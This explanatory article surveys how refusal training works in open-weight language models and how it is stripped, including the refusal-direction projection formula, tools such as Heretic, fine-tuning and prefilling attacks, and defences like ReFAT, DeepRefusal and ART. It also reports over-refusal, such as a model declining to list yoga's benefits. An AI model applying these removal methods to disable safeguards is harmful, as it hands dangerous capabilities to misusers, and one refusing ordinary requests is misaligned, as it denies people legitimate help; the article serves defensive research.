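# The arms race between safety training and tools that remove it from open-weight AI models

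## How refusal is trained into a model and how it can be removed

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on large amounts of text. Most developers of chat models also train them to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon or breaking into a computer. This part of safety training is called refusal training.

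An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can download, run and change it. Refusal removal is any change to a released model that makes it stop refusing. Since 2024, this has taken little money and no harmful training data. Researchers have responded with methods meant to raise tamper resistance, the degree to which safety behaviour survives deliberate changes to the weights.

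### What refusal training changes

A model that has only learned to predict text barely refuses. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) tested this on OLMo-2 1B, a small model whose developer released copies from successive stages of training. The earliest copy refused few of 60 harmful prompts. The copy made after supervised fine-tuning and every later copy refused nearly all of them.

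In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example requests paired with good answers, which for harmful requests are refusals. Many developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and further training makes the preferred ones more likely. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) points out that the resulting refusals are short and formulaic. Llama-2-7B-Chat, an early open-weight model from Meta, opens its refusals with almost the same words whether the request concerns public Wi-Fi or shoplifting.

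This sameness may explain why refusal is easy to remove. Suppose that a model is training on a refusal whose first token is *r*. Labunets shows that the gradient at the model's last layer, meaning the direction in which the training error grows fastest, is

*g* = −*w*ᵣ + *Wp*

Here *w*ᵣ is the vector that the model uses to score the token *r*, and *Wp* is the average of all token vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. Training moves the model's internal activity against the gradient, which is towards *w*ᵣ. If every refusal in the training data begins with the same word, every example pushes in much the same direction, unless the *Wp* term cancels the push. Labunets then measured how widely refusal-related activity spread in OLMo-2 1B using stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that a set of vectors fills. Across 60 prompts, the stable rank was between one and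 three. This is a case study of one small model, but it fits what others have found in larger ones.

A model seems to learn what harm is during pretraining, the initial phase of learning from text, rather than from refusal training. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) followed OLMo-3-7B through 25 stages of training and compared its internal directions by their cosine, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. The model's representation of moral content formed during pretraining, and by the end of pretraining it had a cosine of 0.999 with its final pretrained form. The direction that controls refusal in the finished chat model had a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest forerunner in the pretrained model, so refusal was largely a late addition. Removing it cut the refusal rate from 25% to zero on Reblitz-Richardson's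 test but barely changed the moral-judgment score (0.73 against 0.75).

Safety training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites earlier work in which a common form of preference training left a model's capacity for toxic text intact and taught the model to bypass it. Removing refusal therefore restores access to abilities the model already had.

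### What publishing the weights allows

A company that runs a model on its own servers has protections besides refusal. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, list input filters, rate limits, monitoring and the power to revoke a user's access. None of these apply to a downloaded copy. Anyone who has the file can inspect every weight, record the model's internal activity, and edit or retrain the model as often and for as long as they like.

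The developer also cannot take the file back. A downloaded copy runs without any connection to the developer, who therefore cannot patch it or shut it down. The developer can publish a corrected version, but users who prefer the old one can keep it and pass it on, so any protection must be in the weights before release. Brugere and colleagues therefore assume in their threat model that the defender acts once, before release, and never sees the prompts that the attacker will use.

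### The refusal direction

Most current methods of removing refusal start from a finding about the residual stream. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the residual stream is a running vector of internal activity for each token. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output back to it. The vector has 1,536 numbers in a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter version.

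Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, asked how this vector differs between requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers. They ran each model on a small set of harmful instructions and a small set of harmless ones, averaged the residual stream over each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

*r* = *μ*(harmful) − *μ*(harmless),  *r̂* = *r* / ‖*r*‖

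Dividing *r* by its length ‖*r*‖ gives a vector of length one in the same direction. This normalised difference of means is the refusal direction.

To project the direction out of an activity vector *x*, one computes

*x*′ = *x* − (*r̂* · *x*) *r̂*

This operation subtracts the part of the vector that points along the refusal direction and leaves the part at right angles to it unchanged. Similarly, a shadow cast straight down on the floor keeps an object's length and width but loses its height. Arditi and colleagues first did this while the model was running, at every layer and every token. They then showed that applying the same subtraction once to each weight matrix that writes into the residual stream has an identical effect. This edit is permanent, and the model can no longer write anything along the refusal direction.

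"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing a single direction from the models' internal activations sharply reduced refusal of harmful requests in all of them. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The computing needed to edit a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5.

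Success was uneven, however. On a benchmark of 159 harmful requests, the edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% without its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and 22.6% with it. For Qwen 7B, the figures were 74.8% without the system prompt and 79.2% with it. Anyone who holds the weights can leave out the system prompt, so the figures without it are the better guide to the risk. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof. They named the "refusal direction" for its effect, and leave open whether it represents refusal, harm, danger or something without a simple interpretation.

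### One direction or several

Later researchers have disputed how much of refusal a single direction captures. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent instead of averaging to search for directions that controlled refusal. In every model they tested, they found such directions in cones of up to five dimensions, where a cone is the region between several perpendicular vectors. Directions sampled from these cones controlled refusal, though less reliably as dimensions were added.

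Refusal directions can be perpendicular without being separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction changed the activity along another in later layers. They therefore set a stricter test, in which removing either direction must leave activity along the other unchanged, and found several directions that passed. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together suppressed refusal better than removing the single difference-of-means direction.

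Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, also found many directions but drew a different conclusion. They computed one for each of 11 kinds of non-compliance, from refusing to assist a crime to declining a question that lacks necessary information. The directions were distinct, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet adding any of them to the model's activations had nearly the same effect, raising refusal of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. Removing a direction had less uniform effects. Projecting out the safety direction sharply reduced safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities.

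The two results are compatible, because refusal can occupy several dimensions and still fail when an attacker removes one of them. Young notes that a multi-dimensional representation does not establish that removal has to be multi-dimensional. The extra dimensions matter more to a defender, because a model hardened against the loss of one direction may still be vulnerable through another.

Researchers also disagree about what the direction represents. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that models hold separate signals for harmfulness and refusal, which the difference of means can mix. The harmfulness signal appears at the last token of the user's instruction, and the refusal signal at the end of the formatting tokens that follow. To separate the two, they added a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the request could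 cause harm. Pushing the model's activity along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly". The answer generally stayed "No" when they pushed along the refusal direction, even though the same push makes a model refuse when the instruction appears without the question. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation in five model families; in Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions diverge most in the late layers.

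How separate the signals are probably depends on the model. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of OLMo-3's internal activity between 42 matched pairs of requests and found that refusal responded to a narrow harm signal. About three-quarters of refusal's causal input lay outside the model's broader moral representation. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal drew on a much wider range of moral content. In either case, a model that has lost its refusal direction may still detect that a request is harmful.

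### Three routes past refusal

Abliteration removes refusal by editing a model's weights directly, without retraining the model on examples. Direction-based edits, such as the method of Arditi and colleagues, estimate one or a few refusal directions and remove them. Optimisation-based edits instead fit a change to the weights that makes the model's internal outputs on harmful requests resemble its outputs on harmless requests, while keeping the latter unchanged. Both approaches need example requests but no harmful answers, and free tools such as Heretic automate the work.

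A fine-tuning attack removes refusal by training the model further, usually on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The attacker has to obtain those answers and pay for the training, but the attack can change any of the weights and does not require a theory of where refusal is located in the model. Arditi and colleagues note that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when the data are benign, so a user who adapts a model for ordinary purposes may accidentally remove some of its refusals.

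Prefilling can bypass refusal without changing the model's weights. The person running the model writes the first words of its answer, typically an agreement to help, and the model continues from there. This works because safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), refusal rates with prefilling were 4% or less in both models studied, but harmful content appeared in 48–59% of the Qwen model's replies and only 13–18% of the Phi model's. Many of the other replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers.

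### Why people remove refusal

One common complaint is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Models sometimes decline a question because it contains an alarming word. Zhao and colleagues found cases where a model refused a request even though its internal activity resembled its activity on harmless ones. Some researchers remove refusal to learn how it works, and others to test how well a released model withstands editing.

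Other users object in principle to a model's developer deciding what a program on their own computer may discuss. The field's vocabulary reflects this view. People call the edited models "uncensored", and Young quotes the developer of one optimisation-based method, who describes models as "decensored".

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) lists the main misuse concerns as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and child sexual abuse material. It also reports that public sites already host thousands of uncensored models, and that the best open-weight models may trail the best closed ones by only months. The number of models does not show how many people download them to cause harm.

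Current methods cannot remove needless refusals without also weakening refusal of harmful requests. When Joad and colleagues projected out the safety direction, over-refusal fell towards zero, but refusal of harmful requests also collapsed. A user who only wants fewer needless refusals therefore ends up with a model that also suits someone with worse intentions, and may publish it.

### How researchers measure removal

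Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that the attacked model answers, as scored by a judge. Residual refusal is the share that it still refuses. The two may not add up to 100% because a model can also reply with evasions or gibberish.

Both figures depend on the judge, which is nearly always another program. The crudest judges search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". In a comparison Young cites, phrase-matching scored 0.37 for agreement with human labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A widely used classifier named WildGuard scored 0.61, and language models trained for the task scored about 0.81. Across Young's own 42 edited models, phrase-matching and WildGuard agreed on average but differed by seven percentage points, in either direction, on a typical model. Small gaps between studies that use different judges therefore mean little.

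Brugere and colleagues warn that harm classifiers count incoherent and off-topic replies as safe, so a low attack success rate can also result from a defence that wrecks the model. Careful studies therefore also report over-refusal, the share of harmless test requests that the model refuses, and retained capability, which compares scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding before and after a change. Capability also matters when judging attacks. In one experiment that Young cites, an edit raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

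The last measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, estimates how far an edit has changed ordinary behaviour. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. For two such sets of probabilities, *P* and *Q*, the divergence is

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(token) × log [*P*(token) / *Q*(token)]

summed over all tokens. It is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they move apart. Removal tools commonly compare the original and edited models on harmless prompts and look only at the first token of the reply, which is quick to compute. It is a weak guarantee. Young selected every edit under the same low cap on first-token divergence, and one of them still cost Google's Gemma-4-31B an average of 21.4 percentage points on capability tests.

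## The argument that safety training and removal tools co-evolve

A defence that holds against today's removal tools may fail against next year's. The co-evolution argument treats this as the normal course of events. It has four premises:

1. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the safety training in those copies cannot change.
2. The attacker acts after the defender and can study the finished model.
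3. Each defence exploits an assumption behind current attacks, such as the assumption that an attacker can measure the direction along which refusal lies.
4. Attackers can switch to methods that do not need that assumption.

If all four hold, a defence lasts only until someone adapts to it, and the defender can respond only in the next model. This gives the attacker an advantage, but it doesn't show that the two sides co-evolve. That requires historical evidence that each side responds to the other.

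### Testing the premises

The Chinese company Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used its GLM-5.3 model after release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai announced the model, which has strong hacking abilities, in August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls.

Fixed weights also mean that some new defences can protect only models that have not yet been released. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a defence that makes a stripped model give wrong answers to dangerous questions. It fails if an undefended copy of the same model is already public, because an attacker can compare the two or use the undefended one. The decoy defence of Muhamed and colleagues also assumes that the attacker has no copy from before the defence was added.

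The attacker moves last on any single release, but often does not need a new technique. Russinovich reports that variants stripped of safety training appear within days of essentially every popular model's release. This speed suggests that existing tools worked on the new models with little or no change. If a defence had forced attackers to adapt, a delay would be expected before the first good stripped copy appeared.

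Most published defences fit the premise about assumptions. Tamper-resistant training, for example, targets attackers who retrain the model. *Bait-and-Recover* (2026) presents a defence against weight editing and names two conditions that such an edit must meet: the attacker has to observe an internal signal connected with refusal, and editing against that signal has to change the model's behaviour predictably. The defence corrupts the signal where the attacker reads it and repairs the model's activity one layer later.

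However, some defences do not depend on the method of attack. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so that an attacker can extract less of it from the model, whatever method they use to remove refusal. This still assumes that the attacker cannot easily supply the missing knowledge from elsewhere. Russinovich notes that filtering cannot help models that have already been trained.

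There is good evidence that attackers can work around defences that protect refusal. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Muhamed and colleagues' decoys held the removal tool Heretic to an 18% attack success rate, but an attack that re-estimated the refusal direction after each removal reached 65%. Attackers can also choose a method that the defence does not cover. Young cites a test on Llama-3.1-8B in which abliteration still removed refusals from models hardened against fine-tuning. It succeeded 79–98% of the time, compared with 99% when there was no defence.

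Defences that reduce what an attacker gains are harder to get round, because adapting to them takes more work and gives a less reliable result. To correct the false answers that Russinovich's defence produces, an attacker needs true ones from another source, and someone who has those has less need of the model. An attacker without such a source can ask the same question many times and combine the points on which the answers agree. With 64 answers per question, this recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the test prompts on Qwen3-14B and for considerably more on some other models.

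### The order of moves

The table below lists the main developments from 2023 to November 2026. A response counts as demonstrated only if the later work targeted the earlier method.

| Date | Side | Move | Link to earlier moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Attack | Researchers remove refusal by fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples | Demonstrated: the target is refusal training in general |
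| 2024 | Defence | Researchers publish tamper-resistant training and related methods | Demonstrated: the target is fine-tuning attacks |
| June 2024 | Attack | Arditi and colleagues identify the refusal direction and edit it out of the weights | Chronological only: they studied ordinary chat models |
| 2024–2025 | Defence | Researchers train models to keep refusing without the direction, or to spread refusal over longer replies | Demonstrated: the target is direction-based edits |
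| 2025 | Attack | Heretic automates direction-based edits | Chronological only: it replaces tuning by hand |
| By August 2026 | Attack | Researchers break tamper-resistant training with attacks that involve no gradient-based training | Demonstrated: the target is the defence |
| By September 2026 | Defence | Researchers publish decoy defences, which mislead the attacker's measurements or falsify a stripped model's answers | Demonstrated: *Bait-and-Recover* and Muhamed and colleagues test against Heretic |
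| By November 2026 | Attack | Heretic 2.0 adopts an optimisation-based edit as its default | Unclear: its developer cites newer models, not a particular defence |

The clearest links are cases where an attack shaped a later defence. Several defences from 2024 onwards simulate the loss of the refusal direction during training and train the model to cope with it, which nobody could have designed before researchers found that direction. *Bait-and-Recover* is an even clearer case, since it names Heretic as the attack its defence was built to resist and tests that defence against Heretic's default search, using the tool's own prompt sources.

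There is less evidence that developers of removal tools respond to published defences. Young explains that early direction-based edits required the user to choose a layer and a strength by hand. Heretic automated those choices, which made removal easier for people without expertise but was not a response to any defence.

The switch to an optimisation-based edit is harder to judge. Its developer describes older direction-based methods as "woefully inadequate" on the latest generation of models, so the switch responds to something in those models, but not necessarily to their safety training. Young considers whether newer training spreads refusal more widely, then lists explanations unrelated to how the model represents refusal. A change in architecture can make an edit less effective, later layers can partly compensate for it, and poorly chosen example prompts can distort the estimate of the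 direction.

Whatever the motive, the new method weakens the decoys' underlying assumption that removal tools estimate a refusal direction, because it does not estimate one. It still compares the model's internal outputs on harmful and harmless requests, so a decoy that distorts those outputs might interfere with it. The Heretic results from Muhamed and colleagues and from *Bait-and-Recover* do not show whether such a decoy would work, because both come from direction-based searches.

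Many of the demonstrated attacks on defences come from researchers, sometimes the same ones who built the defence. Muhamed and colleagues devised the repeated-estimation attack that reached 65% against their own decoys, and Russinovich tested his own defence by combining many answers. This is good practice, but a paper that presents both a defence and an attack on it is not evidence that the people who publish stripped models follow the research and adapt to it.

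Safety training can also encourage removal without prompting any technical response, because over-refusal creates demand for models that refuse less. *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* (Wright, 2026) describes a company that markets itself to people tired of such refusals. Over-refusal also hinders people who defend computer systems. Axios reports that Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open-weight models, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its own systems after the safeguards on American models had blocked the work.

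### Whether developers train against removal

The defenders described so far have mostly been researchers who modify other people's models. The argument is about safety training in general, so it also matters whether the companies that release open-weight models respond to removal tools. There is little public sign that they do.

Z.ai has said more than most developers about its protections. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), the company said it had added systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the weights, and it is refusal training, which abliteration removes. Neither this account nor the one in Axios mentions training against abliteration. Z.ai also delayed releasing the weights. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety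 consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as a reason for withholding weights.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's protections in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and keeps the weights of its Claude models private, so they have an interest in the result. But SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, also found weak protections when it evaluated the previous model, GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in that evaluation, so an attacker who wants help with such tasks has no refusals to remove.

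A developer might harden a model without announcing it, to avoid telling attackers what to look for. Young raises the possibility that defences applied during training could make later releases harder to edit. Muhamed and colleagues suggest why developers might not bother: most trained defences require another round of safety fine-tuning for every new version of a model, which is hard to sustain when versions appear so often. Public evidence shows that researchers have repeatedly responded to removal tools, but there is no documented response from the companies whose models people actually strip.

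### How widely stripped models circulate

On 23 May 2026, Heretic's documentation reported that its community had made over 3,000 models with the tool. *Bait-and-Recover* cites this figure and adds that more than 21,000 accounts had bookmarked the project on the site that hosts its code. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026.

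The difference between these two figures does not measure growth, because one counts models made with a single tool and the other counts all models on one platform with a relevant tag, whatever method produced them. A tag also does not show how well the edit worked. Both figures count models rather than users, and a few popular files could account for most of the use.

A company in Palo Alto, also called Abliteration, sells access to stripped models that it runs on its own servers, so its customers no longer need to download anything. Wright reports that on 23 October 2026 it launched a cheaper option, an edited version of a model named DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017. If the last four digits are a date, the edited version followed the original by six days, which would fit Russinovich's estimate. The company markets the product to people who defend computer systems, but Wright points out that others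 may buy it too. In September, TechCrunch had found that the company's AI would write code to steal saved passwords and help cultivate a dangerous pathogen.

Hosting platforms can remove published copies, but removal is piecemeal. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had advertised it for offensive hacking. Other versions stripped of safety training stayed up.

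### The cost of one shared copy

Sharing changes what it means to make removal expensive. Suppose that stripping a certain model costs $10, and that a new defence raises this to $1,000. Someone who has to do the work alone now pays a hundred times as much. But suppose that one person pays the $1,000 and publishes the result, and 10,000 people download it. The cost of removal per user is

$1,000 ÷ 10,000 = $0.10

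Spread across 10,000 users, a defence that raises the cost of removal from $10 to $1,000 raises the average cost per user from a tenth of a cent to ten cents, which is still too little to deter anyone. To raise the average to $10, the defence would have to raise the cost of removal to $100,000.

These numbers are hypothetical, but $1,000 is a realistic order of magnitude for a large model. In *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk (2026) puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200, or 12 cents each if split among 10,000 users. Arditi and colleagues needed $5 or less for a 70-billion-parameter model in 2024. Size probably explains much of the difference, since the previous GLM model had 753 billion parameters.

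The example leaves out the cost of running the model, which is substantial at this size, though a hosted service spreads that cost over its customers too. It also assumes that somebody will pay $1,000 and then give the result away. People who object on principle to models refusing requests may do so, and a company that sells access can recover the money from its customers. If nobody is willing, no copy is shared and the defence succeeds completely. A higher removal cost therefore protects the public mainly by making it less likely that anyone publishes a working copy, and it does little once somebody has.

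Distributing edited models matters as well as editing them. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves. Mass distribution also reaches people who lack the skill or patience to do that.

Sharing can occasionally help the defender. If a model's weights contain a defence like Russinovich's, and someone removes the model's safety training without noticing that many of the modified model's answers are wrong, everyone who downloads that copy gets the same wrong answers. Sharing would help attackers instead if one skilled person found a way to correct the errors and published the corrected version.

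### Replies to the argument

A developer cannot change an old release, but it can study the removal tools in circulation and prepare its next model for them. This need not take much compute. One optimisation run of the decoy method of Muhamed and colleagues takes about two minutes on a single graphics processor.

How much this helps depends on how quickly old models lose their value. A better model makes a stripped copy of its predecessor less attractive, but no less capable. Vonk describes an Anthropic test in which GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release, succeeded 56 times. A stripped copy of GLM-5.3 will keep that ability however well Z.ai protects its later models. Protecting a new model therefore helps most when it can do dangerous things that no earlier open-weight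 model could.

Another reply is that most attackers are not researchers, so even a defence that an expert could break is useful against them. Muhamed and colleagues argue that automated public tools account for most tampering with open-weight models, and that the easiest route is to download a model and run one of these tools on it. The decoys cut Heretic's success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 88.7% to 18%. *Bait-and-Recover* reports that the lowest refusal rate Heretic's search could reach rose from an average of 16.25% to 71.75% across four models.

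Defending against a tool's default method is difficult because defaults change. When Heretic 2.0 made an optimisation-based edit its standard method, every user who updated the tool gained a new attack without having to understand it. The relevant skill is therefore that of the tool's developers and of whoever publishes the best stripped copy. A defence tuned to the current default can protect a model on release day, but it cannot adapt to later versions of the tool.

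Finally, a defence that will eventually fail may still give defenders valuable time. Fasano and colleagues report that when Anthropic gave trusted security teams early access to Claude Mythos Preview, the teams found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 arrived with comparable abilities about five months after Anthropic announced its model. Z.ai also gave selected security partners access before it published the weights.

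In both cases, withholding the weights provided the time. Hardened weights would have to provide it by lengthening the interval between a model's release and the first good copy stripped of its safety training. That interval is now a matter of days. If a defence extended it to several months, software companies could use the model to find and fix flaws in their software before most criminals had an unrestricted version. The benefit would be smaller for biological weapons, because a few months is rarely enough to develop and distribute a vaccine or treatment.

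## Training refusal to survive the loss of its internal direction

Several teams have retrained chat models to keep refusing after a direction-based edit. Extended-refusal training changes the wording of the refusals a model learns. ReFAT, DeepRefusal and abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) deliberately damage the model during training and teach it to stay safe in that state. All four methods fine-tune a finished chat model on roughly ten thousand examples or fewer.

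### Longer refusals

Abu Shairah and colleagues trained models to replace the usual formulaic refusals with three-part ones: a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal, and a short ethical reason. When asked how to fake the sender of an email, for example, a retrained model explains what email spoofing is, declines to give techniques, and describes the harm that phishing does. The team collected 4,289 harmful prompts and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a refusal of this kind to each. To keep the models useful, they added 5,711 harmless requests with helpful answers, then fine-tuned three small chat models on the mixture.

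They then abliterated the original and retrained models. For each model, they chose the direction whose removal cut refusal most while leaving at least 70% of replies coherent. The table gives the results on 550 harmful questions.

| Model | Residual refusal, original model | Residual refusal, retrained model | Coherent replies, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20.7% | 92.7% | 89.1% |
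| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 96.2% |

All three retrained models refused every question before the edit, and their refusal rates fell by at most 9.1 percentage points after it. The original models' rates fell by 78 to 80 points. A second judge, Llama Guard, scored the retrained Qwen2.5-1.5B at 89.3% after the edit instead of 96.7%, still far above the original model's score after the same edit.

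The training lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by only 0.6 to 1.3 points. Abliteration then did more damage to two of the retrained models than to the originals. The retrained Llama-2 lost a further 4.6 points on MMLU, while the original lost 0.7. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal has become entangled with the model's general abilities. That helps the defender, because an attacker who removes refusal also gets a worse model.

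Why the method works is less clear. One possible reason is that an extended refusal opens with a description of the topic, so its first words vary from request to request. Labunets found that varied openings can spread the changes made by refusal training over more directions, which makes refusal harder to remove by subtracting a vector. If this is the reason, the varied openings may matter more than the ethical reasoning, but Abu Shairah and colleagues did not test the parts of their refusals separately.

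Their explanation is that a model can still refuse after abliteration if its average internal activity on harmful prompts remains distinct from its average on harmless ones. Abliteration shrank the distance between the two averages by 38% in the original Qwen2.5-1.5B but by only 13% in the retrained version. The Llama-2 results fit this explanation less well. After abliteration, the original model kept a larger distance than the retrained one (83 against 61) but refused far less often.

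### ReFAT: training with the direction removed

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) grew out of research on jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past refusal without changing the model. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) studied four kinds of jailbreak and found that all of them shifted the model's activity away from the refusal direction, towards its activity on harmless requests. When the researchers restored the activity along that direction, the jailbreaks largely stopped working. They concluded that removing the direction could imitate many different attacks using little compute.

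ReFAT takes 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, 5,000 harmless conversations, and 150 harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. It then fine-tunes the model to minimise

*L* = −*p* E[log *P*(*y* | *x*, *H* − *R*)] − (1 − *p*) E[log *P*(*y* | *x*, *H*)] − E[log *P*(*a* | *u*, *H*)]

Here *x* is a harmful request and *y* is the refusal the model should give, while *u* is a harmless request and *a* is a helpful answer to it. *H* is the model's residual-stream activity, *R* is the refusal direction at each layer, and *H* − *R* is the activity after the training procedure has removed that direction. *P* is the probability the model assigns to a reply, and E is an average over the training examples.

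The first term makes refusal more likely when the direction has been removed. The second does the same with the direction in place, as in ordinary refusal training. The third keeps the model answering harmless requests, since otherwise it could minimise the loss by refusing everything. The number *p* sets how often training removes the direction. Yu and colleagues used 0.5. At *p* = 0, the method reduces to ordinary refusal training.

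Fine-tuning changes the model's internal activity, so an estimate of the direction soon goes out of date. ReFAT recomputes it every four training steps from a fresh sample of harmful and harmless requests. This needs about 50% more forward passes (runs of the model on an input) than ordinary fine-tuning. An earlier method that searches for new jailbreak prompts during training needs more than 2,500 forward passes per step.

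On Llama-3-8B, removing the direction produced harmful answers to 53.3% of test requests before ReFAT and 10.4% after. The retrained model gave harmful answers to 7.6% with no attack, so the attack added less than three points. Attack success fell from 85.6% to 21.1% on Mistral-7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma-7B. MMLU scores changed by less than a point. Mistral became somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, while the other two models' refusal rates on those requests barely changed.

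Ordinary refusal training on the same data left the attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B at 50.8%, so the improvement came from training the model to refuse without the direction. This result also makes it less likely that extended refusals are robust only because they add more refusal training.

The attack still visibly affected the retrained Llama-3. When asked how to steal someone's identity, it began with a jaunty "The old 'don't do this' alert!" and then refused. Yu and colleagues observed that the original model began in a similarly friendly tone but then gave instructions.

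Yu and colleagues also argue that losing the refusal direction is close to the worst disturbance an attacker could cause. They compared it with 99 random directions for each request. The refusal direction mattered far more than the random ones, but a deliberate search might still find a more damaging direction.

### DeepRefusal: removing the direction at random

DeepRefusal also trains the model with the direction removed, but only in randomly chosen places. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, compute the direction once, on the original model, and keep it fixed throughout training. For the activity *h* at a particular layer and token, the training computes

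*h*′ = *h* − *QM*(*r̂* · *h*) *r̂*

This is Arditi and colleagues' projection with two random switches added, *Q* and *M*, each set to 0 or 1. *Q* turns the removal on or off for a whole layer, and *M* does so for a single token. In the recommended version each switch is on half the time, so training removes the direction at about a quarter of the layer and token positions, and the model has to produce a refusal from the activations that remain.

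The method also trains the model to resist prefilling. Some training examples supply the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model learns to break off and refuse. These examples cut the success rate of prefilling on Llama-3-8B from 83.7% to 0.4%, but they made no difference to the model's resistance to removal of the refusal direction.

Training took about 45 minutes on one graphics processor, with 2,000 harmful, 4,000 harmless and 500 borderline examples. Xie and colleagues then re-estimated the refusal direction on each retrained model and removed it everywhere. The attack's success rate fell from 92.5% to 0.2% on Llama-3-8B and from 78.9% to zero on Gemma-7B, but only from 90.4% to 36.9% on Llama-2-7B. The team's main figure, a reduction of about 95%, is an average across several models and kinds of attack, so it doesn't show the weaker result on Llama-2-7B.

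These numbers are not directly comparable with those for ReFAT, because the tests used different requests and slightly different forms of the attack. Removing the direction from an undefended Llama-3-8B succeeded 53.3% of the time in tests by Yu and colleagues and 92.5% of the time in tests by Xie and colleagues.

DeepRefusal left Llama-3-8B's knowledge score almost unchanged, but its score on MT-Bench, which rates conversation quality out of ten, dropped from 6.9 to 5.9. Ordinary refusal training accounted for much of the drop, since it alone lowered the score to 6.3.

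### ART: training against the worst edit

ReFAT and DeepRefusal alter the model's activity while it runs. Abliteration-resistant tuning, which Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, introduced, simulates the weight edit itself. It needs harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and repeats these steps:

1. Estimate a refusal direction at every layer.
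2. Try removing the direction from the weights of each layer in turn, and keep the edit that makes the harmful answers most likely.
3. Work out which change to the edited model's weights would make those answers less likely, and apply that change to the original weights.
4. At the same time, train the unedited model to keep giving refusals.

Step 3 takes a shortcut by assuming that a change that helps the edited model will also help the original model once someone edits it. To save computing time, Kuo and colleagues also chose the worst layer only once every ten training steps.

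ART only makes harmful answers from the damaged model less likely, whereas ReFAT trains that model to refuse. An attacked model could therefore satisfy ART's objective with an evasive or confused reply.

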